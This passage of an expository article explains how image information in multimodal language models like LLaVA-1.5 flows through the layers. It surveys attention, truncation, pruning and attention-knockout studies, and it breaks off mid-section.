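# How information about visual tokens flows through the layers of multimodal language models, and what the logit lens can show of it

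## How an image enters a language model and passes through its layers

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Many papers call it a vision-language model (VLM) or large vision-language model (LVLM). A common design combines a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a set of vectors. The connector, a small trained network, converts these into vectors of the size that the language model takes as input. The converted vectors, usually one for each small square of the image, are the visual tokens. The language model passes them through its layers along with the user's question and produces an answer one word at a time.

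Every operation in this process is known exactly, but researchers disagree about how deep into the network the visual tokens still matter, when their content reaches the words of the question, and whether the tokens come to resemble words. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a tool that translates a vector from the middle of the network into vocabulary words. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing measurements of different things, and a concrete model helps to distinguish them.

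LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example of a multimodal language model (MLLM). Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from the vision encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it is open and simple, and much of the research on visual tokens uses it or a close relative. The language model makes up more than 95% of its parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Some MLLMs work differently. Flamingo, an earlier model, brings image information into the language model through separate cross-attention layers, so its text sequence contains no visual tokens.

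### From pixels to visual tokens

A user gives the model a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks, "What animal is this?" The software first converts the image to 336 by 336 pixels. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation recommends padding the image to a square to match the original code, while Neo and colleagues describe cropping it, which can remove part of the dog. The encoder then divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in total, each 14 pixels wide.

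CLIP's developers trained it to give matching images and captions similar vectors. According to Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, the version in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. Inside the encoder, every patch exchanges information with every other, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear can also carry information about the lawn. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer and discards one extra vector that CLIP uses to summarize the whole image.

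The connector then widens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, sizes that *OnceSelect* (2026) spells out for the same architecture:

$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$, $p_i$ is the resulting visual token, and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. The connector handles each patch separately, so 576 patches give 576 visual tokens. The first LLaVA used a single linear map instead. Liu and colleagues found that replacing it with two layers raised the score on MME, a benchmark of visual perception, only slightly, from 1323.8 to 1355.2.

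Information about the dog stays mostly in the tokens where the dog appears, even though the encoder mixes patches freely enough that it could be anywhere among the 576 tokens. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing selected visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, and counting how many correct identifications became wrong. When they replaced the tokens over an object and their immediate neighbours, 33 tokens on average, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing 40 random tokens had that effect in about 2% of cases. Earlier work had suggested that a few background tokens with unusually large values store global information. Replacing those tokens removed the object in only 5% of cases, which is evidence against the idea that the model relies chiefly on them, though there were only about three per image. The 72%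 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary photographs, because Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. This excluded pictures in which the model could infer the dog from its surroundings, such as a leash and a lawn.

### One sequence, 32 layers

A tokenizer splits the question into word pieces, and the language model looks up a learned vector for each piece in its embedding matrix. LLaVA's code, by Liu (2023), then replaces the image placeholder in the prompt with the visual tokens. The resulting sequence consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the 576 visual tokens row by row, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. If the question is short, visual tokens make up over nine tenths of the sequence. Each layer of the language model applies the same weights at every position, whether it holds a visual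 token or a word piece.

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds at one position after one layer. Write $h_i^l$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^0$ for the input, which is either a visual token or a word's embedding. The language model has 32 layers, a count that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives, and each layer adds two terms to what was there before:

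$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The term $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the connector's output remains part of the sum in every later hidden state at its position. Counting the input, each position has 33 hidden states, which is why some papers describe this model as having 33 layers.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. From each incoming hidden state, learned linear maps produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much of the value at $j$ flows to $i$:

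$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back to 4,096 numbers. This formula describes one attention head. A layer runs several in parallel and adds up their contributions. The feed-forward network widens the vector at each position, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the vector again. Because it works on each position alone, it can change the information in a dog token but can't move it to other positions. Both formulas omit the rescaling of the vectors before each step.

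The matrix $M$ is the causal mask. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is zero where $j \le i$ and minus infinity where $j > i$. Minus infinity becomes a weight of zero after the softmax, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Language models need this restriction because they learn to predict the next word, and a position with access to that word could simply copy it.

After layer 32, the first word of the answer depends on one hidden state alone, the one at the last position $n$, which is the final token of the prompt. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ holds one column of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,064 vocabulary items, and multiplying it with the hidden state gives one score, called a logit, per item:

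$$p(\text{next word}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U^{\top} h_n^{32}\right)$$

If all goes well, "dog" gets the highest score. The model appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next word.

Attention in layer $l$ uses the hidden states from layer $l-1$, so layer 32, the last layer, uses what the visual positions held after layer 31. Nothing uses their hidden states after layer 32, so the final hidden state of a dog token has no effect on any answer, whatever word it may resemble.

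### The question cannot reach the image

When the image comes before the question, the mask also prevents the question from affecting the hidden states at the visual positions. In layer 1, a visual position receives information only from positions at or before its own, and none of those contains any part of the question, so its hidden state after that layer is the same for every question. Layer 2 starts from these hidden states and has the same mask, so its output at the visual positions is also the same for every question, and so on up to layer 32. All the hidden states at the 576 visual positions are therefore identical whether the question about the photograph is "What animal is this?" or "Is the sky cloudy?" Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, make this point about the two models they study and about most current ones.

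The visual positions therefore cannot emphasize the dog in response to a question about an animal. Any selection the question requires must happen at text positions, in the question or after it. In the attention formula, the keys and values of the dog tokens are fixed before the question arrives, and only the queries at text positions vary with it. The visual tokens still change from layer to layer, sometimes a great deal, but these changes depend only on the image and any text that came before it.

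The mask also treats the image as a sequence, like text, so within the language model a patch can draw on the rows above it but not on the rows below. The encoder reduces the effect of this asymmetry because it has already mixed information between patches in both directions.

None of this holds when the question comes before the image, so an experimenter who uses that order is studying a different computation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaVA with the image placed at random before or after the first question (*Visual Instruction Tuning*). The documented prompt format for LLaVA-1.5 puts the image first. Preprocessing code derived from LLaVA's, in a copy on Hugging Face, moves the image placeholder to the front of the user's message even where the data had it elsewhere.

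### Training scores only the text

LLaVA-1.5 learned in two stages. In the first, on 558,000 image-text pairs, only the connector changed. In the second, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, the language model changed too, while the encoder stayed frozen. In both stages the objective was to make the correct text probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$$

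In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write the loss for their own models in nearly this form. The sum runs over the words of the answer or caption and has no term for the visual positions. Liu's code explicitly excludes those positions by setting their labels to a value that the software ignores. They would have no obvious label anyway, because the next item after a patch is another patch, and the vocabulary has no word for it.

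Nothing in training directly requires a visual token to predict a word. The loss would be unaffected if the unembedding matrix turned a dog token into "banana" at every layer, as long as the text positions could still extract the information needed to predict the next token. The objective also never compares a visual token with a word embedding, so any alignment between them is a by-product, even though Liu and colleagues describe the first stage of training as aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings.

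Training does indirectly encourage the connector to produce vectors that behave somewhat like words. In the first stage, a frozen network trained entirely on text has to turn the connector's vectors into a good caption, and word-like vectors may be the easiest way to make that possible. Only experiments can show how strong this effect is.

### Four questions about the dog

Suppose the model answers "dog". A researcher might want to know at least four things about a visual token on the dog's head, and papers often use the same phrases for all of them.

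Researchers test whether visual tokens influence the answer by removing or altering them, at the input or from a chosen layer onward, and measuring how the answer changes. The result depends on the layer, since a token that is necessary at layer 2 can be unnecessary at layer 25. Claims that visual processing "converges" in the shallow layers are largely claims about this influence.

Transfer is the copying of the dog tokens' content to text positions. To study it with attention knockout, the experimenter sets further entries of the mask $M$ to minus infinity, so that chosen text positions receive nothing from the dog tokens in chosen layers, and measures the damage to the answer. Given the architecture, an image can influence the answer only if transfer happens somewhere, but transferred content may not affect the answer, since the dog tokens' content may well be copied even when the question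 is about the sky. If deleting the dog tokens after layer 20 changes nothing, either their content had already moved or the answer never depended on it, for example because the model guessed "dog" from a leash.

Readability is whether anyone can read "dog" from the token's hidden state. The methods for testing it translate or classify the hidden state without changing the computation: the logit lens, probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states), and LatentLens, with which Krojer and colleagues look up the most similar hidden states of words in real sentences. A negative result may only mean that the method cannot decode the form in which the content is stored, and a positive result does not show whether the hidden state influences anything. The clearest case is the hidden state after layer 32, where "dog" may be perfectly readable even though the state has no effect.

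A researcher may be able to read "dog" from a visual token even if the model doesn't use that information. The token can still affect the answer through other content, such as its colour or position, so its influence doesn't show that the model used "dog". To test use, researchers change that particular content and see whether the answer changes accordingly, or check whether the content is present when the answer is wrong. Veikherman and colleagues take the second approach. If the model answered "cat" when shown a dog, they would count the error as a failure of utilization if its visual tokens contained evidence of the dog, and as a failure of representation if they didn't. They can't observe this evidence directly, so they infer its presence from a probe. Because the probe may miss evidence that is there, or report a dog because of the lawn around it, they calculate bounds on the share of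 each kind of error as well as an estimate.

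## Influence on the answer: convergence in shallow layers, divergence in deep ones

Visual tokens make up most of the sequence, so knowing how long the model needs them could make MLLMs cheaper to run. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, published at NAACL in April 2025, to understand the models. They concluded that image information "converges" in shallow layers and "diverges" in deep ones.

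They define information flow as the influence of image, question and system tokens on the tokens of the answer. In shallow layers, the visual tokens have a sizeable effect on the answer, and this effect comes mainly from the part of the image that the question concerns, such as the patches showing a dog when the question is about the dog. They call these two observations together convergence. In deep layers, the influence scatters over unrelated patches and fades, which they call divergence, dispersion or sparsity. The cliff layer is the layer after which the image no longer contributes to the answer.

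Zhang and colleagues use "convergence" and "divergence" to describe how visual tokens influence the answer. People also use "convergence" to mean that visual tokens become more similar to words, but a visual token for a dog could converge in the first sense while its hidden state stayed unlike that of any word.

### How much attention goes to the image

One of their two measures is the share of an answer token's attention that goes to the image. They average the attention weights over the $H$ heads of a layer and add up the weights on the visual positions:

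$$A_{ij}^l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{img}}^l = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} A_{ij}^l$$

Here $i$ is the position that predicts a word of the answer and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of 576 visual positions. The rest of the attention goes to the question and to the system prompt, a fixed introduction that LLaVA's usual chat format places before the image. In LLaVA-1.5 the image's share drops steeply over the first five layers and is already below 2% after layer 3. It stays low through layer 31 and rises sharply at layer 32.

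Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, had already reported that deep layers attend little to the image. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs and found that visual tokens received 50% of the attention that system tokens received in the first two layers, and 0.21% after that. The 0.21% compares an average visual token with an average system token, so it is not the image's share of all attention. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, count 35 system tokens. Since the system prompt takes 85% of the attention in deep layers, the image's total comes to about 3%. Lin and colleagues themselves measured 5%.

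The system prompt gets most of the attention, which Lin and colleagues explain as an attention sink. A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so even when there is nothing useful to gather, the weight has to go somewhere, and it goes to tokens that carry little meaning. This is more plausible than the explanation from Chen and colleagues, who suggest that shallow layers gather image information into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image and that deep layers then attend to these anchors. The system prompt can't be such an anchor, because it comes before the image and the causal mask keeps all image information out of it.

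Chen and colleagues used their observation to design FastV, a pruning method that discards the visual tokens that receive the least attention. Discarding half of them after layer 2 left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over four benchmarks almost unchanged, at 69.7 against 69.8. Discarding 90% lowered it to 55.2, mostly through losses in captioning, so the model still needed many of the tokens after layer 2 despite the little attention they received. In a retrained copy of the model, choosing which half to discard at random rather than by attention lowered the average by less than one point. Half the tokens can therefore be removed harmlessly probably more because neighbouring patches duplicate each other than because attention identifies the useless ones. Heavier pruning can do serious damage. *FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping 192 of the 576 tokens with FastV lowers LLaVA-1.5's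 score on POPE, a test of whether the model can identify which objects are present, from 85.9 to 64.8.

### LLaVA-CAM

Zhang and colleagues use a second measure alongside attention, because an attention weight doesn't show how the answer would change if a token were different. This measure, LLaVA-CAM, uses gradients and belongs to a family of methods that draw a heat map over an image to show which regions support a network's output.

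Suppose the answer is "dog". LLaVA-CAM first adds up the logits of the words in the answer to get a single number $z$. It then takes the hidden states inside one layer, after the attention step and the normalization that follows it, and computes how $z$ would respond to a small change in them. Each of the 4,096 dimensions is a channel, and $F_k$ stands for the values of channel $k$ across the image:

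$$G_k = \frac{\partial z}{\partial F_k}, \qquad \text{Heat} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k F_k\right)$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how much channel $k$ supports the answer. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this family, computes this weight by averaging the gradient $G_k$ over all positions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only patches that raise the score of "dog" remain visible. The 576 results, arranged in 24 rows of 24, form a heat map.

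A single heat map can be noisy, so the method adds random noise to the photograph $N$ times and averages the maps:

$$\text{LLaVA-CAM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Heat}(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

It then divides the map by its maximum and overlays it on the photograph. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the maps settle on the relevant region in early layers and scatter in later ones. On POPE and on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images, the maps stay on the relevant region from the first layer until much deeper layers.

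The final division gives the brightest patch in every map a value of one, however much or little the layer matters. The maps are therefore evidence of where influence comes from, but not of how strong it is. A scattered map in a deep layer might mean that the image no longer affects the answer, or that many patches each contribute a little.

Layer 32 is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-CAM shows many features contributing there, in line with the rise in attention. But after the attention step of layer 32, nothing at a visual position can reach the answer, so the true gradient there is zero. If the map is bright anyway, its weights $w_k$ must come from gradients at other positions, such as the last one. The map then shows which patches have large values in channels that matter at those other positions. *ShortV* (2025) measures the influence of visual tokens directly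 by freezing them in one layer and recording how much the output changes, and the score for the last layer is exactly zero.

### Removing all 576 tokens

Truncation is a more direct test than either measure. Zhang and colleagues removed all 576 visual tokens from a chosen layer onward, let the text tokens continue alone, and recorded the model's score. They repeated this for different layers and plotted the score against the layer of removal. The curve levels off at the cliff layer, after which removal no longer does any harm. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

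| Dataset | Task | Cliff layer | Normal score | Score with truncation at the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 12 | 65.00 | 66.48 |
| TextVQA | Questions about writing in the image | 18 | 59.34 | 60.02 |
| POPE | Yes-or-no questions about objects | 24 | 84.70 | 85.51 |
| CHAIR | Captions with invented objects (lower is better) | About 30 | 13.80 | 13.80 |

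The layer numbers are approximate. For POPE, Zhang and colleagues give 24 in one passage and 22 in another.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-VL, InternVL, InstructBLIP, Shikra and LLaVA-1.6. These models have different connectors, so the researchers attribute the pattern to the language model, although they tested only models of about 7 billion parameters. In their results, truncation at the cliff never lowered a score and raised some by up to 1.7 points. If truncation had no effect, chance should have produced a few small losses. Either late visual tokens do slight harm, or choosing the cliff layer from the same curves favoured layers where the score happened to be high.

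*HiDrop* (2026) reports a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the visual tokens in shallow or middle layers makes performance collapse, while removing them beyond layer 24 barely lowers it. In *VisiPruner* (2025), dropping the tokens from layer 26 onward lowered the score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, from 61.95 to 61.91.

The word "shallow" doesn't fit these numbers well. The visual tokens matter through about three quarters of the network on POPE, and through nearly all of it in captioning. The relevant region may stand out early, but the visual tokens still affect the output in much later layers.

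Zhang and colleagues propose that attention rises at layer 32 because this is a "retrospective" layer, in which the model attends again to the image and the question before producing an answer. They describe the idea as speculative and unverified in their limitations. Unlike the bright heat map, the rise in attention could affect the answer, because the last position can still draw on the visual positions' states after layer 31. But truncation from layer 12, 18 or 24 also removes the visual tokens from layer 32, and accuracy didn't fall, so these answers don't require the model to attend to the image again there.

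### How 2% of the attention can matter

On TextVQA, the image gets less than 2% of the attention after layer 3, yet removing it before about layer 18 lowers accuracy. This is partly because removing the image early takes away a small share of attention in many layers, and the losses add up. In addition, a token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, and value vectors differ in length, so the weight alone doesn't determine the size of the contribution.

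A head that puts 98% of its attention on system tokens and 2% on the image can still be influenced slightly more by the image. If the value vectors of the system tokens have length 1, those of the visual tokens have length 50, and the vectors within each group point in the same direction, then the system tokens contribute a vector of length 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 and the image contributes one of length 0.02 × 50 = 1. These numbers are invented and extreme, but attention sinks make the situation plausible, because a sink is useful to a head precisely when its value vector adds little.

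*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight, for language models that handle only text. Jha and Kim (2026), in *CAPA*, apply the idea to visual tokens. For each visual token $i$ they compute

$$C_i = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{i,h}\,(x_i W_{V,h})\,W_{O,h} \right\rVert_2$$

where $A_{i,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives the token from the position of the most recent word, $x_i$ is the token's hidden state, and the matrices $W_{V,h}$ and $W_{O,h}$ turn it into the vector that the head would add. The sum comes before the norm, so contributions from different heads can reinforce or cancel each other.

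Jha and Kim found two clusters among visual tokens with the extreme activations typical of attention sinks. Some contribute almost nothing despite high attention, while others contribute a great deal, and a ranking by attention alone can't tell them apart. To test whether the difference matters, Jha and Kim pruned three quarters of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at a given layer. The model scored 48.64 on TextVQA with all tokens. With pruning at layer 5, it scored 42.56 when the tokens to keep were chosen by attention and 46.70 when they were chosen by contribution. At layer 16, the scores were 47.38 and 48.38, respectively.

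They conclude that pruning in late layers is safe with any method, but in their own results, keeping evenly spaced tokens at layer 16 lowered the TextVQA score to 37.87. Writing in an image may occupy only a few patches, and an evenly spaced selection can miss most of them. Layer 16 is also just before the sharp drop that Zhang and colleagues found for this dataset, so a loss there is unsurprising.

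$C_i$ is a better guide to a token's influence on the answer than attention is, but it measures only what one token adds at one layer. The vectors from several hundred tokens may partly cancel, and later layers may not use the result. Jha and Kim compute $C_i$ only for visual tokens, so their results don't show how the image's total contribution compares with the text's.

In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned attention scores in selected heads and layers with patterns that don't depend on the question. They used patterns based on the vision encoder, patterns based on the amount of visual detail in each patch, and random noise. With noise in layers 18–23, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VMCBench, a collection of questions from 20 datasets, rose from 48.71 to 50.70. With noise in selected heads throughout layers 1–27, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's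 score rose from 74.34 to 74.76. They conclude that much of the attention computation in these models is redundant.

The redundancy depends heavily on the layer. Noise in layers 2–7 of LLaVA-1.5 cut the VMCBench score to 36.34, while noise in layers 12–17 left it at 46.92. Some heads are essential even in deep layers. When Xi and colleagues replaced every head in layers 21–27 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, its score fell from 66.79 to 30.14. They used VMCBench to select the layers and heads, which probably inflates the gains on that benchmark, though performance held up fairly well on the others. Their results support the view that the learned attention pattern matters less in deep layers than in shallow ones. They don't isolate the effect of attention to the image, because a head with random scores also attends randomly to the words of the question.

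Xi and colleagues also see a sign of misdirected attention in the links between patches. When the model answered correctly, 13.1% of the strong attention links between patches involved the object in question, compared with 4.2% when it answered incorrectly. The object's size could explain at least part of this difference. A small dog covers few patches, so it has few links, and it is also harder to recognize.

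### Dispensable because the content has already moved

If truncating the visual tokens doesn't reduce accuracy, one can conclude that their content has moved only after ruling out that the answer never depended on the image. Zhang and colleagues still measured an accuracy of 47.5% with no visual tokens at all, which they attribute to questions such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?".

Lin and colleagues ran the controls needed to rule this out. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MME, whose yes-or-no questions give even a guessing model a good part of the points:

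| What the model receives | MME score |
|---|---|
| The image in all 32 layers | 1866.10 |
| No image | 970.89 |
| The image in layers 1–16, then no visual tokens | 1872.43 |
| A blank white image in layers 1–16, then no visual tokens | 845.39 |

In the last two conditions, the model can use only text positions after layer 16. The conditions differ only in the image shown before that point, yet their scores differ by more than 1,000 points, so the text positions must have received the relevant content within the first 16 layers. This is strong evidence that the late visual tokens are dispensable on MME because their content has already moved to the text positions.

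The experiment doesn't show when the information moved. Lin and colleagues write that the transfer is complete within the first few layers, but their result is equally compatible with most of it happening in layers 10–16. Truncation gives the latest layer by which the transfer could have happened, and finding the layers that do the copying requires a method such as attention knockout.

Nor does a harmless truncation prove that the intact model ignores the late visual tokens. If the text positions and the visual positions both hold the fact that the animal is a dog, removing either copy may leave the answer unchanged while the normal computation draws on both. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Lin and colleagues use a stricter criterion to choose a layer for withdrawing the tokens. They compare the probabilities of the next word with and without withdrawal, and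 pick the first layer $K$ from layer 5 on where the difference is small:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\Vert\, p_K\right) < \eta$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and $\eta$ is the tolerance.

*From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) uses such measures to follow the change gradually. The experiment deletes the same set of visual tokens either before the language model or at a later layer, up to layer 8 counting from zero. Deleting them at layer 8 instead of before the language model reduced the divergence in the answer's word probabilities by 57.7% on average. The tokens had therefore passed on part of their effect by layer 8. Some of that effect may have gone to the surviving visual tokens, so this is weaker evidence of transfer to the text than Lin and colleagues' result with the white image.

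In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the visual tokens bypass the first layers of the language model and enter later. Skipping the first six layers preserved or slightly improved general performance, and skipping the first five to seven improved accuracy on vision-centred tasks. These results complicate the idea that shallow layers do most of the visual processing. The skipped layers include those where the image receives the most attention in LLaVA-1.5, so high attention, like low attention, seems to be an unreliable sign of whether visual tokens need a layer.

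This is compatible with the damage that Xi and colleagues caused by adding noise to the attention scores in layers 2–7, because that noise also disrupts the processing of the question. When the image enters late, the text positions can process the words normally until then. *ShortV* fits the milder effect of late entry. Freezing visual tokens in the initial or deep layers, so that these layers no longer update them, changes the output less than freezing them in the layers between.

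### Why the cliff moves with the task

Zhang and colleagues attribute the different cliff layers to the amount of reasoning each task requires. A science question needs many layers of reasoning after the model has taken in the image, so the image's contribution must end early, at layer 12. Checking whether a dog is present needs fewer, and describing a picture fewer still. Lin and colleagues suggest the opposite, that more complex tasks may need visual tokens in more layers.

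The datasets differ in too many ways to settle this. ScienceQA supplies a lot of text, and a model can answer some of its questions without the picture. If the image affects only a minority of answers, accuracy may level off early for that reason alone. Answers in TextVQA and POPE more often depend on details that the question doesn't reveal. Answer length also matters. A multiple-choice answer can be one letter, while a caption names many things. For each new word, the model may have to work out what to mention next before it can collect the matching visual details, so it would need the image until deeper layers.

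Captions are also measured differently from the other tasks. CHAIR counts captions that mention objects absent from the image, so a caption that became vaguer after truncation might not score any worse. A sharp decline in performance at layer 30 on CHAIR therefore isn't quite comparable to one at layer 12 in accuracy, and neither is a fixed property of the model.

In long answers, a model's dependence on visual tokens can also change as it writes, because the words already written can carry visual content forward. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning, and removes the visual tokens after a set number of generated tokens. Removing them early lowers performance, but removing them after about 200 tokens causes minimal loss on most benchmarks. On MMStar and HallusionBench, performance recovers fully by about 100 tokens.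 Early removal does more damage on WeMath and LogicVista, which test mathematical and logical reasoning. These results concern dependence over the course of an answer rather than across layers, but they count against any general rule that harder reasoning lets a model do without the image sooner.

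## Transfer: when visual content reaches the text positions

The visual information that LLaVA-1.5-7B uses for MME has reached the text positions by layer 16 of 32, as the white-image experiment showed. Attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions in chosen layers, can narrow down which layers transfer it. Mor Geva and colleagues developed the method to study how text-only language models recall facts, and several groups have since applied it to images. Their results agree fairly well about the middle layers but conflict about the first few.

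### How attention knockout works

Suppose the model correctly answers "dog" to "What animal is this?". The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p_1$ of "dog".
2. Choose source positions (such as the 576 visual tokens), target positions (such as the words of the question) and a window of consecutive layers.
3. In every head of those layers, set the mask entry $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $i$ is a target and $j$ is a source. The targets now receive nothing directly from the sources.
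4. Run the model again and record the new probability $p_2$ of "dog".
5. Compute the relative change, move the window up by one layer, and repeat.

$$\Delta = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%. The answer may stay the same, since "dog" can still be the most probable word at 0.32.

Blocking attention to the image also shifts that attention to other positions. If half of a question word's attention in some head goes to the image, blocking the image doubles all its other weights in that head. The probability of "dog" may fall because image content is missing, or because the extra weight on other positions distorts what the text positions receive. Resolving much of the conflict about shallow layers requires knowing which of these causes the drop.

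### Two drops in LLaVA

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang and colleagues who named the cliff layer) applied knockout to four models from the LLaVA family: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3. The most detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

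The researchers used nine-layer windows and about 5,500 GQA questions of six types. Three types offer a choice between two attributes, two categories or two spatial relations. The others ask where in the picture something is, what two objects have in common, or whether either of two things is present. They kept only questions that the models mostly answered correctly.

Blocking the question positions from the visual tokens lowered the probability of the answer the most. With the window centred on layers 0–4, the probability fell by about 60% on average. A smaller drop followed around layer 10, about 21% for four of the question types and less for the two that involve comparing or combining objects.

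Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on questions about attributes, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking it from attending to the image had little effect, though it slightly affected questions about where something is. So for these short answers, image content reaches the last position mostly through the question's words.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used GQA's object boxes to separate the patches containing the relevant objects from all other patches. Blocking the other patches produced most of the early drop, while blocking the object patches produced most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the model first copies a general impression of the whole image into the question, then adds information about the objects the question asks about. In the example of the dog on the lawn, something like "outdoor scene,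 grass" would arrive first and the dog's details later.

Consistent with this account, when a question offers two attributes or two categories, the later image content moves into the correct option around layer 10 but not into the wrong one. Blocking attention from the last position to the wrong option made the correct answer more probable.

The answer appeared at the last position soon afterwards. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix there at each layer, the probability of the lowercase answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network. In later layers, the capitalized form became more likely. In the Llama 3 model, the capitalized answer appeared without the lowercase form coming first.

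The early drop is harder to interpret than the later one. It was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the Llama 3 model showed only one visible drop until the researchers separated the object patches from the rest. A nine-layer window reaches four layers to either side of its centre, so the windows centred on layers 0–4 are the only ones that include layer 0. The early drop covers about the same range, so blocking layer 0 might account for most of it, though the layer numbers are approximate.

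### Saliency scores and a shift after layer 3

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, also place most of the transfer in shallow layers. They start from gradients, which allow them to score every link without blocking it:

$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the task, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The entry $I_l(i,j)$ is a rough estimate of how much the loss depends on the flow from position $j$ to position $i$. A link with a large attention weight gets a low score if changing the weight would hardly affect the answer.

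They then add up the scores for two kinds of link. With $\mathcal{I}$ for the visual positions and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the question positions, the scores are

$$S_{vt} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Q}}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} I_l(i,j), \qquad S_{vv} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} I_l(i,j)$$

$S_{vt}$ measures flow from the image to the question, and $S_{vv}$ measures flow among the visual tokens. (The paper's formula for $S_{vt}$ has the positions the other way round, which would make the score zero under the causal mask.)

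On ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a much higher $S_{vt}$ than $S_{vv}$ in layers 1–3, but a higher $S_{vv}$ in layers 8–16. Yin and colleagues propose that the visual tokens pass most of their information to the question in the shallow layers, then consolidate the rest among themselves.

Flow among visual tokens can affect the answer only if the result reaches text positions in a later layer. If the flow at layer 16 affects the loss, some transfer to the text must happen in layer 17 or later. A high $S_{vv}$ in layers 8–16 is therefore evidence that transfer continues well past layer 3.

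The two scores are also hard to compare with each other, because they sum over different numbers of links. The causal mask allows about 166,000 links among 576 visual tokens, while a question of 50 tokens has only 28,800 links to the image. How each score changes from layer to layer is more informative than which is higher.

Yin and colleagues supported the scores by cutting the links from image to question in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cutting them in the first five layers changed the model's predictions a great deal, and cutting them in the last five changed them much less. This comparison leaves out the middle layers, where other researchers find the most important transfer.

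For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they compared the two kinds of blocking in successive pairs of layers:

$$D_l = \log\frac{E_{vv,l}}{E_{vt,l}}$$

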